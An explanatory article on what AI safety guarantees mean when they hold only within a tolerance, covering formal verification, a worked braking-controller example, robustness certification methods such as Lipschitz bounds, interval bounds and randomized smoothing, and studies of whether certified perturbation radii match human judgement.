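# What a Safety Guarantee Means When It Holds Only Within a Tolerance

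## What a tolerance is and where it enters a guarantee

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system meets a specified requirement under specified conditions, backed by a mathematical proof, a statistical bound, or a test with a fixed rule for passing. Aircraft and nuclear power plants must pass strict safety certification before they operate, and many researchers want something comparable for AI systems that drive cars or act on their own.

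Few of these guarantees cover their requirement exactly. For the rest, somebody has chosen a tolerance, which is the amount by which the checked statement may depart from the full requirement and still count as met. For example, a proof may cover only inputs close to the ones somebody checked, a solver may treat two slightly different numbers as equal, and a test may pass a model that gets one case in a hundred wrong.

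*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a measurement guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines a tolerance as the difference between the highest and lowest permitted values of a property. In one of its examples, a grocery scale must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g under a standard 1 kg weight, so the tolerance is 1 g. The guide uses a separate pair of limits for the measured value because measurements have errors. These errors can lead an inspector to accept an item that breaks the permitted limits or reject one that meets them. According to the guide, where to put the limits is a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a deviation. The same is true for AI systems, with the added difficulty that people use "tolerance" there for quantities with different units.

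### The parts of a guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish that a design meets a precise requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system must have. The verifier returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. The paper's running example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The property is the guarantee's specification, and the environment model supplies the guarantee's conditions.

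For systems that learn from data, the conditions are the hard part of a guarantee. A traditional proof about a program holds for all inputs of some type, but a learned model, as Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI*, is only meant to work on the sort of data the world produces. Whoever writes the guarantee therefore has to state which data that is. Wing adds the data as an explicit term beside the model and the property. She also asks why we should trust the assumptions about unseen data, since they may well be the ones used to build the model, and suggests checking them separately, with statistical tools or by inspection.

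Besides proof, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) accepts a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing effort grows. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues against ranking guarantees on a single scale, because they are of different kinds. A deterministic check supports a claim about each item that passes, while a statistically calibrated gate supports a claim about a population of items but not about any single one. A proof of a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical bound on a broad one, because they guarantee different things.

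Tan also separates the requirement people care about from the formal version that a machine can check. A robustness certificate, for example, establishes that a classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs near a given one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a stable answer may still be wrong. If the model is confidently mistaken at the given input, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for all the nearby inputs. Nobody chose the size of this gap between the requirement and its formal version, and no number measures it, so it is not a tolerance and tightening a tolerance does not close it.

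### Sound and complete checking

Many verification problems come down to showing that f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in some domain. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this form for neural networks. The verifier may return true, false or unknown. It is *sound* if the statement is true whenever the verifier returns true, and *complete* if the verifier returns true whenever the statement is true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives, where a "positive" is a verdict that the statement is true.

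Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues note that a plain search for failures, which returns true if it finds none, is complete because it always returns true when no failure exists. It isn't sound, because it can miss a failure that does exist. Methods based on bounds are sound but can be incomplete. They compute a range that encloses every value the network can produce, and if the whole range satisfies the property, so does the network. If the range is too loose, the method cannot decide, even if the property holds.

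Getting both can take a lot of computation. For common networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), complete verification is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. The meaning of "complete" also varies slightly. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the model is not robust. If such a verifier always finishes, this means nearly the same thing, because the lack of a counterexample then shows that the model is robust.

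A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound on paper. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark contributed by the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. Every problem in it has a counterexample, and some of the counterexamples were planted where standard attacks struggle to find them, so a verdict of "safe" probably means the verifier has a bug. On earlier benchmarks, if no tool could find a counterexample to a hard problem, there was often no way to check a tool's claim that the problem was safe.

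Soundness is also relative to the specification the checker was given, and a tolerance changes that specification. A sound method can therefore approve a system that breaks the requirement its users had in mind. The small example below shows several ways this can happen.

### One braking controller, four checks

Suppose a controller must stop a car travelling at x metres per second when an obstacle appears, where x is between 0 and 10. Let f(x) be the car's final distance from the obstacle minus the minimum allowed gap, in metres. The requirement is f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 10]. The controller meets it except between 4.50 and 4.51 m/s, where f(x) falls as low as −0.001, meaning the car can stop a millimetre too close. A sound and complete check of the exact requirement would therefore return false.

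**The region of inputs.** An engineer obtains a certificate of radius ε = 0.4 around each whole-number speed, proving that the margin stays non-negative at every speed within 0.4 m/s of it. All eleven certificates are correct, but together they cover 80% of the range and leave gaps, including the one from 4.4 to 4.6 m/s where the dip lies. A radius of 0.5 would have closed the gaps, but a sound method could not have certified that radius around 5 m/s, because the dip begins 0.49 m/s away.

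A second engineer puts the tolerance in the numerical constraint, giving a solver the formula "there is a speed at which f(x) < 0" and a slack of δ = 0.01, or one centimetre. Solvers of the kind proposed by Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* return either "unsat", meaning that no such speed exists, or "δ-sat", meaning that one exists once the formula is relaxed by δ. For this controller "unsat" would be false, so the solver returns δ-sat. But it may also return δ-sat for a controller that is safe at every speed, if the margin shrinks to 5 mm at its narrowest, because 5 mm is within the slack. Gao and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. That is reasonable for a car, but the engineer still can't tell from the answer alone whether the controller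 is unsafe or is safe with a small margin.

**The share of cases allowed to fail.** A third engineer draws 300 speeds uniformly at random. The dip takes up a thousandth of the range, so the sample misses it with probability 0.999^300, about 74%. By Tan's figures, 299 clean cases are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The 1% is the limit on the failure rate p, and the remaining 5% is α, the permitted chance that this limit is wrong. (Letters differ between fields, and Tan writes α for the first and δ for the second.) The conclusion is true despite the dip, because the real failure rate is 0.1%. The converse mistake is to infer from one violation that failures are common. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) notes that a verifier which finds one violation leaves open how many more there are, so it defines a violation rate, the share of the input space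 that fails.

**The pass mark.** A fourth engineer runs 1,000 random cases and passes any controller that succeeds in at least 99% of them. On average, this controller would fail one case, and the rule allows ten, so it would fail the test only about once in a hundred million attempts. Even if the engineer required success in every case, it would pass 37% of the time.

### One per cent of what

All four engineers might report that the controller is safe "to within 1%", but the phrase has no meaning until they say what the 1% is a percentage of. The table shows four readings of the phrase, each applied to the controller above and to two variants. One variant stops five metres too close in the same narrow band of speeds, and the other stops a millimetre too close at every speed.

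| "Within 1%" means | 1 mm short, 4.50–4.51 m/s | 5 m short, 4.50–4.51 m/s | 1 mm short at every speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe within 0.1 m/s (1% of the range) of each whole-number speed | True | True | False |
| Never more than 0.01 m (1% of a metre) short | True | False | True |
| Short at no more than 1% of speeds | True | True | False |
| At least 99% of 1,000 random cases pass | Almost certain | Almost certain | False |

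None of the three controllers meets the requirement. The first satisfies every reading, and the other two get opposite results on the second row. Small changes to the controllers distinguish the remaining rows. If the millimetre dip moves to speeds between 5.00 and 5.01, the certificate at 5 disappears, but the results for the other readings don't change. A controller that falls short at 1.2% of speeds violates the third reading but still passes the 1,000-case test about a third of the time, because the score from one run can differ from the controller's failure rate.

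Robustness can also mean several things for an image classifier. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists four questions about a model's robustness: whether any small change to an input alters the answer, how large a change can be without ever altering the answer, which change does the most damage, and what proportion of random changes alter the answer. A model can keep the same answer under nearly all random changes even though some small change would alter it.

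### Which errors, on which side, and who picks the cases

We can see what a given tolerance leaves open by asking which errors it permits, whether those errors fall on the safe or the unsafe side, and who or what selects the cases that fall within it.

In the first case, the certificates put no limit on what happens in the gaps between them, so a shortfall at 4.5 m/s could be one millimetre or five metres without contradicting them. A permitted failure rate limits how often the controller fails but not how severely, whereas a numerical slack limits the severity but not the frequency.

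Whether a tolerance falls on the safe or unsafe side depends on how someone set up the check. In the solver example, the formula describes the failure, so relaxing it can make the solver flag a safe controller but never pass an unsafe one. If the engineer had instead relaxed the requirement to "never more than a centimetre short", the same 0.01 would have let real violations through. Failure rates and pass marks below 100% are always on the unsafe side because they allow some failures.

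Whether a small share of failures is a small risk depends on the answer to the third question. The dip covers 0.1% of speeds, so a car whose speed varies evenly over the range would rarely be in it. But a delivery vehicle whose limiter holds it at 4.505 m/s would be in the dip for most of the day, and somebody who wanted the car to stop too close would choose a speed in the dip. Zhao accordingly assigns worst-case measures to security, where an attacker picks the input, and proportions to reliability in benign settings.

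A US federal standard adopted in May 2024 requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, and in its track tests the car may not touch the vehicle or mannequin in front of it. Carmakers petitioned for two tolerances. One would allow contact at low speed, such as 10 km/h, and the other would allow for variability by using repeated trials with a pass mark, such as five clean runs out of seven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rejected both in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), on the ground that avoiding contact altogether is practicable and meets the need for safety. The industry had a point about variability. In NHTSA's own tests of 2023 models, only one vehicle could avoid contact in every scenario for braking behind another vehicle, and it did not do so on every run of the hardest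 scenario. NHTSA replied that manufacturers are responsible for controlling variation between vehicles of the same model, so carmakers have to allow for that variation in their designs. It is uncertain whether they will have to do so by the deadline of September 2029. When Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) reviewed the rule in April in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, litigation and a regulatory freeze had left its status unresolved.

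The standard still has slack in the region of inputs. Its track tests go up to 100 km/h, but the braking system has to operate behind another vehicle at speeds up to 145 km/h. Between those two speeds, the standard requires the system to work but doesn't test whether it avoids a collision, and how often cars travel that fast depends on their drivers.

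## How robustness certificates for small input changes are computed

In the braking example, an engineer certified a radius of 0.4 m/s around each whole-number speed. Speed is a single number, so a plot of the stopping margin would have shown much the same thing. An image classifier takes thousands of numbers as input. Nobody can plot its behaviour or try every nearby image, so a certificate has to come from a mathematical argument about the network.

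A classifier f is *ε-robust* at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Those inputs make up the perturbation ball of radius ε. The definition needs a measure of distance, and two are common. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 under the maximum distance lets every value in the image move by two of its 255 steps at the same time. (Whether either distance captures the changes that matter is a separate question.)

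A failed attack does not establish robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of a handwritten eight that a small network classifies correctly. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no image within a distance of ε = 0.1 from the original that changed the answer. Exhaustive search found an image within the same distance that the network classifies as a two.

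A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary between them, and a simple formula gives the distance from x to that boundary. The boundary of a neural network has no such formula, so the methods below compute a radius that is guaranteed not to exceed the true distance but may be much smaller. A small certified radius can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the method greatly underestimates the distance.

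### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest, so what matters is how fast the gap between the top two scores can close. If the input moves by ε, the whole vector of scores moves by at most Lε in Euclidean distance. The gap closes fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, Lε/√2 each, which narrows it by √2·L·ε. The answer can't change as long as that is less than the original gap, so the certified radius is

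radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

With a gap of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.354. With L = 10 it would be 0.035.

This kind of certificate needs the least computation, because a single run of the network gives the gap. The hard part is estimating L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but often a poor one. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Using 4 instead of 1 reduces the radius in the example from 0.354 to 0.088, although the network's behaviour is the same. Brau and colleagues note that a better estimate of L doesn't solve the whole problem, because ordinary training does nothing to push the boundary away from the data.

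Researchers therefore build networks whose constant is known to be 1. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without changing its length, so multiplying the layers' constants does not overestimate the network's constant. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and until recently most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a method that needs less computation and trained models with up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their biggest model classifies 57.0% of images correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a certificate at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. For a radius of 1, they trained a separate model, which reaches 41.0% and 22.4%.

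The choice of radius also affects which model looks best. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, an older design called AOL certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, against 45.9% for the smaller LipNeXt model that Hu and colleagues tested. At 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 71.2% and AOL 64.0%.

### Interval bounds and branch and bound

Another approach is to bound the network's values over the whole perturbation ball, layer by layer. Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit. In a linear layer, it applies the layer to the midpoints of the ranges as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. For an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, it only needs to apply the function to both ends of each range. The whole process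 takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Take a tiny network with two inputs and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and suppose that the answer is safe when y > 0. At the input (1, 0.5) the output is 1. The table follows two perturbation balls through the network, using the maximum distance.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
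| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Computed lower bound on y | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| True minimum of y | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.1 the bound is positive, so the method certifies the input. At ε = 0.3 the network is still safe everywhere in the ball, but the bound is −0.2, so the method can't certify the input. The bound is too low because the method subtracts the highest value of the second term, which occurs only at x₁ = 1.3, from the lowest value of the first term, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.7, and no single input gives both values. In this example the computed bound is 1 − 4ε and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so the method certifies only radii below 0.25, although the network is safe for all radii below 0.5.

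*Branch and bound* fixes this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If we split the range of x₁ at 1.0, the lower bound on y is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the first half and 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 in the second. Both are positive, so the input is certified at ε = 0.3 after one split. Splitting into quarters raises the bound to 0.25, and finer splits bring it as close to 0.4 as we like. The choice of variable matters, though. If we split x₂ at 0.5 instead, the bound for the lower half is still −0.2.

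An image has too many inputs for this to work well, so verifiers for larger networks usually split on the ReLU units. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative gives two cases. It either outputs zero or passes its input through, and it is linear in both cases. With k such units there can be 2^k cases, so complete verification can take a long time. In practice, a verifier can discard most cases early if its bounds are tight, so the leading tools replace plain intervals with linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the inputs.

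Results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of how much the extra work achieves. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines such bounds with branch and bound, proved 1,982. Not all of the difference is due to splitting, since the winner also has tighter bounds and other solvers to fall back on.

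The other remedy for loose bounds is to train the network to have tight ones. Gowal and colleagues added a term to the training loss that uses worst-case scores, where the correct class's score is at the bottom of its range and every other class's score is at the top. Half of the final loss came from this term, and they raised ε slowly from zero because training was otherwise unstable. The resulting networks had tight interval bounds. The share of CIFAR-10 test images that could not be verified at 8/255 fell from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%. This was a surprise because earlier work had suggested that better results would need more elaborate bounds.

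### Randomized smoothing

Both methods so far depend on the network's inner workings. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, but it certifies a different classifier from the original. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius this construction can guarantee.

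The argument is simplest with two classes. Suppose f returns class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, where p_A is more than a half. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know nothing else about f, so we have to assume the f for which this move lowers class A's share the most. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst-case f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with class A on the side where x started.

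The noise along any one direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a share p_A of the copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must therefore be at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The attacker's move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, and A keeps its majority until the centre gets there. The certified radius is therefore

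R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. If p_A is all we know about f, no method can certify a larger radius, because f might be the worst case.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. The bound is used in the formula in place of p_A. If it is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time.

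The sampling adds a second tolerance besides ε. An unlucky sample can put the bound above the true p_A, and the certificate may then be false. Cohen and colleagues set the permitted chance of this, α, to 0.001 for each input. Over 10,000 inputs we should therefore expect up to 10 false certificates, and nothing identifies which ones they are. With the same number of samples, a stricter α shrinks the certified radius only slightly. Setting α to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, is enough to give 95% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are true.

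There is also a ceiling on the radius, however stable the classifier is. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. (The stricter α above would lower it to about 3.7σ.) The ceiling rises very slowly with more samples. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies of each image, or more than seven hours per ImageNet image at the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported. Raising σ is quicker, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images and makes more mistakes:

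| Euclidean radius | σ | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These ImageNet results are from Cohen and colleagues (2019). A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. At that radius, their certified accuracy of 37% is well above the 22.4% of the largest LipNeXt model, but the LipNeXt certificates are deterministic and each require only one run of the network.

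A smoothing certificate applies to g, an idealised classifier that takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system can use only finitely many. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains if the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate doesn't rule out frequent abstention under attack, because an attacker can make the vote close while staying just inside the certified radius. Frequent abstention may itself be a safety problem for a system that must always give an answer, such as the perception module of a moving car.

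### Certified accuracy

Some certified answers are stable but wrong. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran randomized smoothing on 2,048 ImageNet images with a standard network. At a radius of 0.14, 70.06% of the images received a certificate, but only 56.08% received both a certificate and a correct answer, so about one certificate in five was attached to a wrong answer.

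For this reason researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. The table gives current figures from Ladner and colleagues for CIFAR-10 under the maximum distance. CNN-7 is a network of seven convolutional and linear layers, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the standard architecture for this kind of work. All four networks were trained with methods designed to make them certifiable. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

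| Network | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images for which the model is both right and robust. When the verifier runs out of time, the image doesn't count as certified, but it may still be robust. For CNN-7 at 2/255, the true share is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and for the wide version it is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which network is more robust, even though the wide one has lower certified accuracy in the table. The wide network's larger range does show that it is harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification is becoming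 a bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can establish the result in a reasonable time. The timeouts alone used about 35 days of machine time across these two networks and two others trained on another dataset.

This family of methods has improved little at a radius of 8/255. The networks of Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% in 2018, compared with 35.49% here. Lipschitz-based methods do better, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes them as the undisputed state of the art at this radius.

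Certified accuracy covers only the inputs tested, so a figure of 66.04% on 10,000 images does not certify the next image the system receives. Any general claim about future images would need a statistical argument about how the test images were drawn. Alternatively, the system can compute a certificate for each new image as it arrives. If an attacker may already have altered the image by at most ε, a certificate of radius ε around the altered version is still useful, because the original lies within that radius and must get the same answer.

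Certifying each image as it arrives is practical for a Lipschitz network, which needs only one run. It is much less practical with a verifier, which may need more than 1,000 seconds per image, or with smoothing, which needs thousands of runs.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed weakening the guarantee to avoid most of the computation that smoothing requires. Their method replaces the certificate with a test that adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the image if the predicted class scores above a threshold.

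To choose the threshold, they take between 200 and 500 unlabelled images and run the full smoothing certificate on each. The images that fail to get one are the ones that the cheap test might wrongly approve. The threshold is the lowest at which such approvals are rare enough. The result is a *marginal* guarantee. Over future inputs, the test approves an image whose answer an attacker has changed in at most 5% of cases on average. (Zargarbashi and colleagues write α for the 5%, but it is a failure rate, p in the notation used so far.)

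On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the method cut the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51. Fifty of these decide the label by vote, and the certificate itself uses the remaining one. The share of images approved fell from 70.06% to 56.11%, and the share both approved and correctly classified fell from 56.08% to 48.53%. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. Another version runs the full certificate whenever the single-run test rejects an image, which recovers the lost approvals but needs 829 runs on average.

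The savings shrink quickly at larger radii. The calibration images are unaltered, but the threshold has to hold for altered ones, so calibration must use a target false-approval rate below 5%. The method's formula gives a target of about 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, about 0.4% at 0.5, and less than 0.1% at 0.75. At 0.5, the test approves only 29.01% of images, compared with 54.65% for full smoothing. Even with no false approvals, 500 calibration images can support only a rate of about 0.2%, which is above the target at 0.75, and Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for the basic method at that radius. They do report one for a variant that uses much heavier sampling during calibration and a different model.

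The user gives up the guarantee for the individual image. In ordinary smoothing, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for every input. Under the marginal guarantee, errors can be concentrated in one group of inputs. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs, the test could wrongly approve every image in it and use up only one of the five permitted percentage points. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, including those the test rejects, so if the test approves 56% of images, up to about 9% of the approved ones can be wrong.

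Even the average can exceed 5% for a particular set of calibration images, because the guarantee also averages over the choice of that set. In one experiment with a different model, the measured rate was 5.79%. The guarantee also fails if the unaltered inputs start to differ from the calibration images, and the test then needs to be recalibrated. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore suggest the method for uses that can absorb some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. It is poorly suited to systems where one wrongly approved input could cause an accident.

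## Whether the certified radius matches the changes that matter

Whoever chooses the perturbation ball for a robustness certificate makes two assumptions that no verifier checks. The first is that every input in the ball has the same true label (the one people would give). If some inputs have a different label, the ball is too large, and the certificate guarantees some wrong answers. The second is that no change that could cause harm lies outside the ball. If one does, the ball is too small or has the wrong shape.

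### When the ball contains a different digit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the first assumption on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had made networks robust at large radii. One such network, by Zhang and colleagues, had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4 under the maximum distance.

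For a digit, 0.4 is a big change. Most pixels are close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink), so within this radius an attacker can fade unwanted ink to 0.6 and raise the background to 0.4 wherever a new stroke should go. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could label them all correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues altered the digits in two ways. For the automated set, they used a program to match each of 100 test images with a similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The program then moved the test image towards its match as far as the radius allowed. For the hand-made set, one of the researchers altered 50 digits in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70%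 of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Alteration | Images whose label people changed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Automated, radius 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, radius 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, radius 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made, radius 0.4 | 88% |

On the automated images at 0.4, the certified network gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of these images (the paper also gives 63%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones. A network that never changed its answer would do about the same, since people kept the original label for 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it established that the answer stayed the same on images where the answer should have changed.

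When images were perturbed within a radius of 0.4 and people gave them a new label, an ordinary network with no defence agreed with the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a model with 60% accuracy under attack at that radius by the usual measure, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from small sets of images, but every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues compared did worse than the undefended one, and training against larger perturbations reduced agreement further.

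An earlier paper by much the same team, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives a simple example of how this happens. It describes a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If the original pixels are all 0 or 1, changing them by less than 0.5 can't affect its answer, so it is perfectly robust to changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But an image of a 1 that somebody has altered to look like a 4 can round back to exactly the original image.

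Certified accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because researchers score it against the label of the unaltered image. MNIST also makes the problem harder to see, because its digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude features work well on them. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of pixels above 0.5 predicts the digit eight fairly well in MNIST, even under changes of 0.4, although it is presumably a poor predictor of eights in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

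### Whether a better distance is possible

A distance that matches human judgement might fix this, but it would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for distances they call *aligned*, meaning that, for every input, all inputs of the same class are closer to it than any input of another class. Given an aligned distance, we can classify perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving every new input the label of the nearest example, which is always from the right class. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

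The proof is sound, but the definition is much stricter than a certificate needs. It requires a photograph of a cat to be closer to every other photograph of a cat, in any pose or light, than to any photograph of a dog. A certificate at x needs only that no input within ε of x has a different label. Pixel distances fail the definition but meet this weaker condition at small enough radii, since changing every pixel by 1/255 will almost never turn a cat into a dog. The result therefore rules out a perfect distance but not useful approximate ones.

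Approximate distances can be circular, though. If we built the distance from the classifier being certified, two inputs would be close exactly when the classifier treated them alike, so every certificate would be trivially true and so useless. A learned distance has to be built independently of that classifier, and any errors in it carry over to the guarantee.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) is some evidence that approximate distances help. The method tries to separate large perturbations that change the label people would give from those that preserve it, partly with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a trained network. As the weight on a term of this kind increases, the attack switches from perturbations that change the human label to ones that preserve it. This result concerns training and doesn't supply a certificate. *On the Effect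 of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses human labels, which take more work to collect. Ten people labelled 500 digits altered by the method of Tramèr and colleagues, and the experiments compared training on the most common human label with training on the label of the starting image.

A different radius for each input would also help. The distance to the nearest image with a different label varies between images, so a radius that suits one will be too large for another.

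### Where 8/255 came from

The most common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 under the maximum distance. Jacobsen and colleagues write that Goodfellow and colleagues originally proposed robustness to small pixel changes as a toy task for comparing models. Madry and colleagues used 8/255 in their influential training experiments of 2017, and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, kept it. The choice seems to have been based on how the altered images looked and the convenience of a shared number, rather than on a measurement of how large a change must be before people start to see something else.

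In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 participants recruited online looked at original and altered MNIST images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. The alterations were meant to fool a network, and nearly all the attacks needed to change no more than 112 of an image's 784 pixels (14.29%). People could still read the great majority of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues later made alterations meant to change what people see, and they changed the label people gave to 55 of 100 digits by altering about 26 pixels on average. A ball contains both kinds of alteration, so we can't establish that a radius is safe by showing people only the images that an attack on a network produces.

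People can probably see a change of 8/255, though it is usually claimed to be invisible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified perturbed images more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. A change of 8/255 is also usually said never to alter the class people see. The trials don't refute this, because someone can notice that a picture of a horse looks odd and still see a horse.

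In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim on the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the humans did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Most of those were ambiguous, but 39% clearly showed an object of the wrong class and misled most of the human labellers in the same way as the network. If people got all the other images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%.

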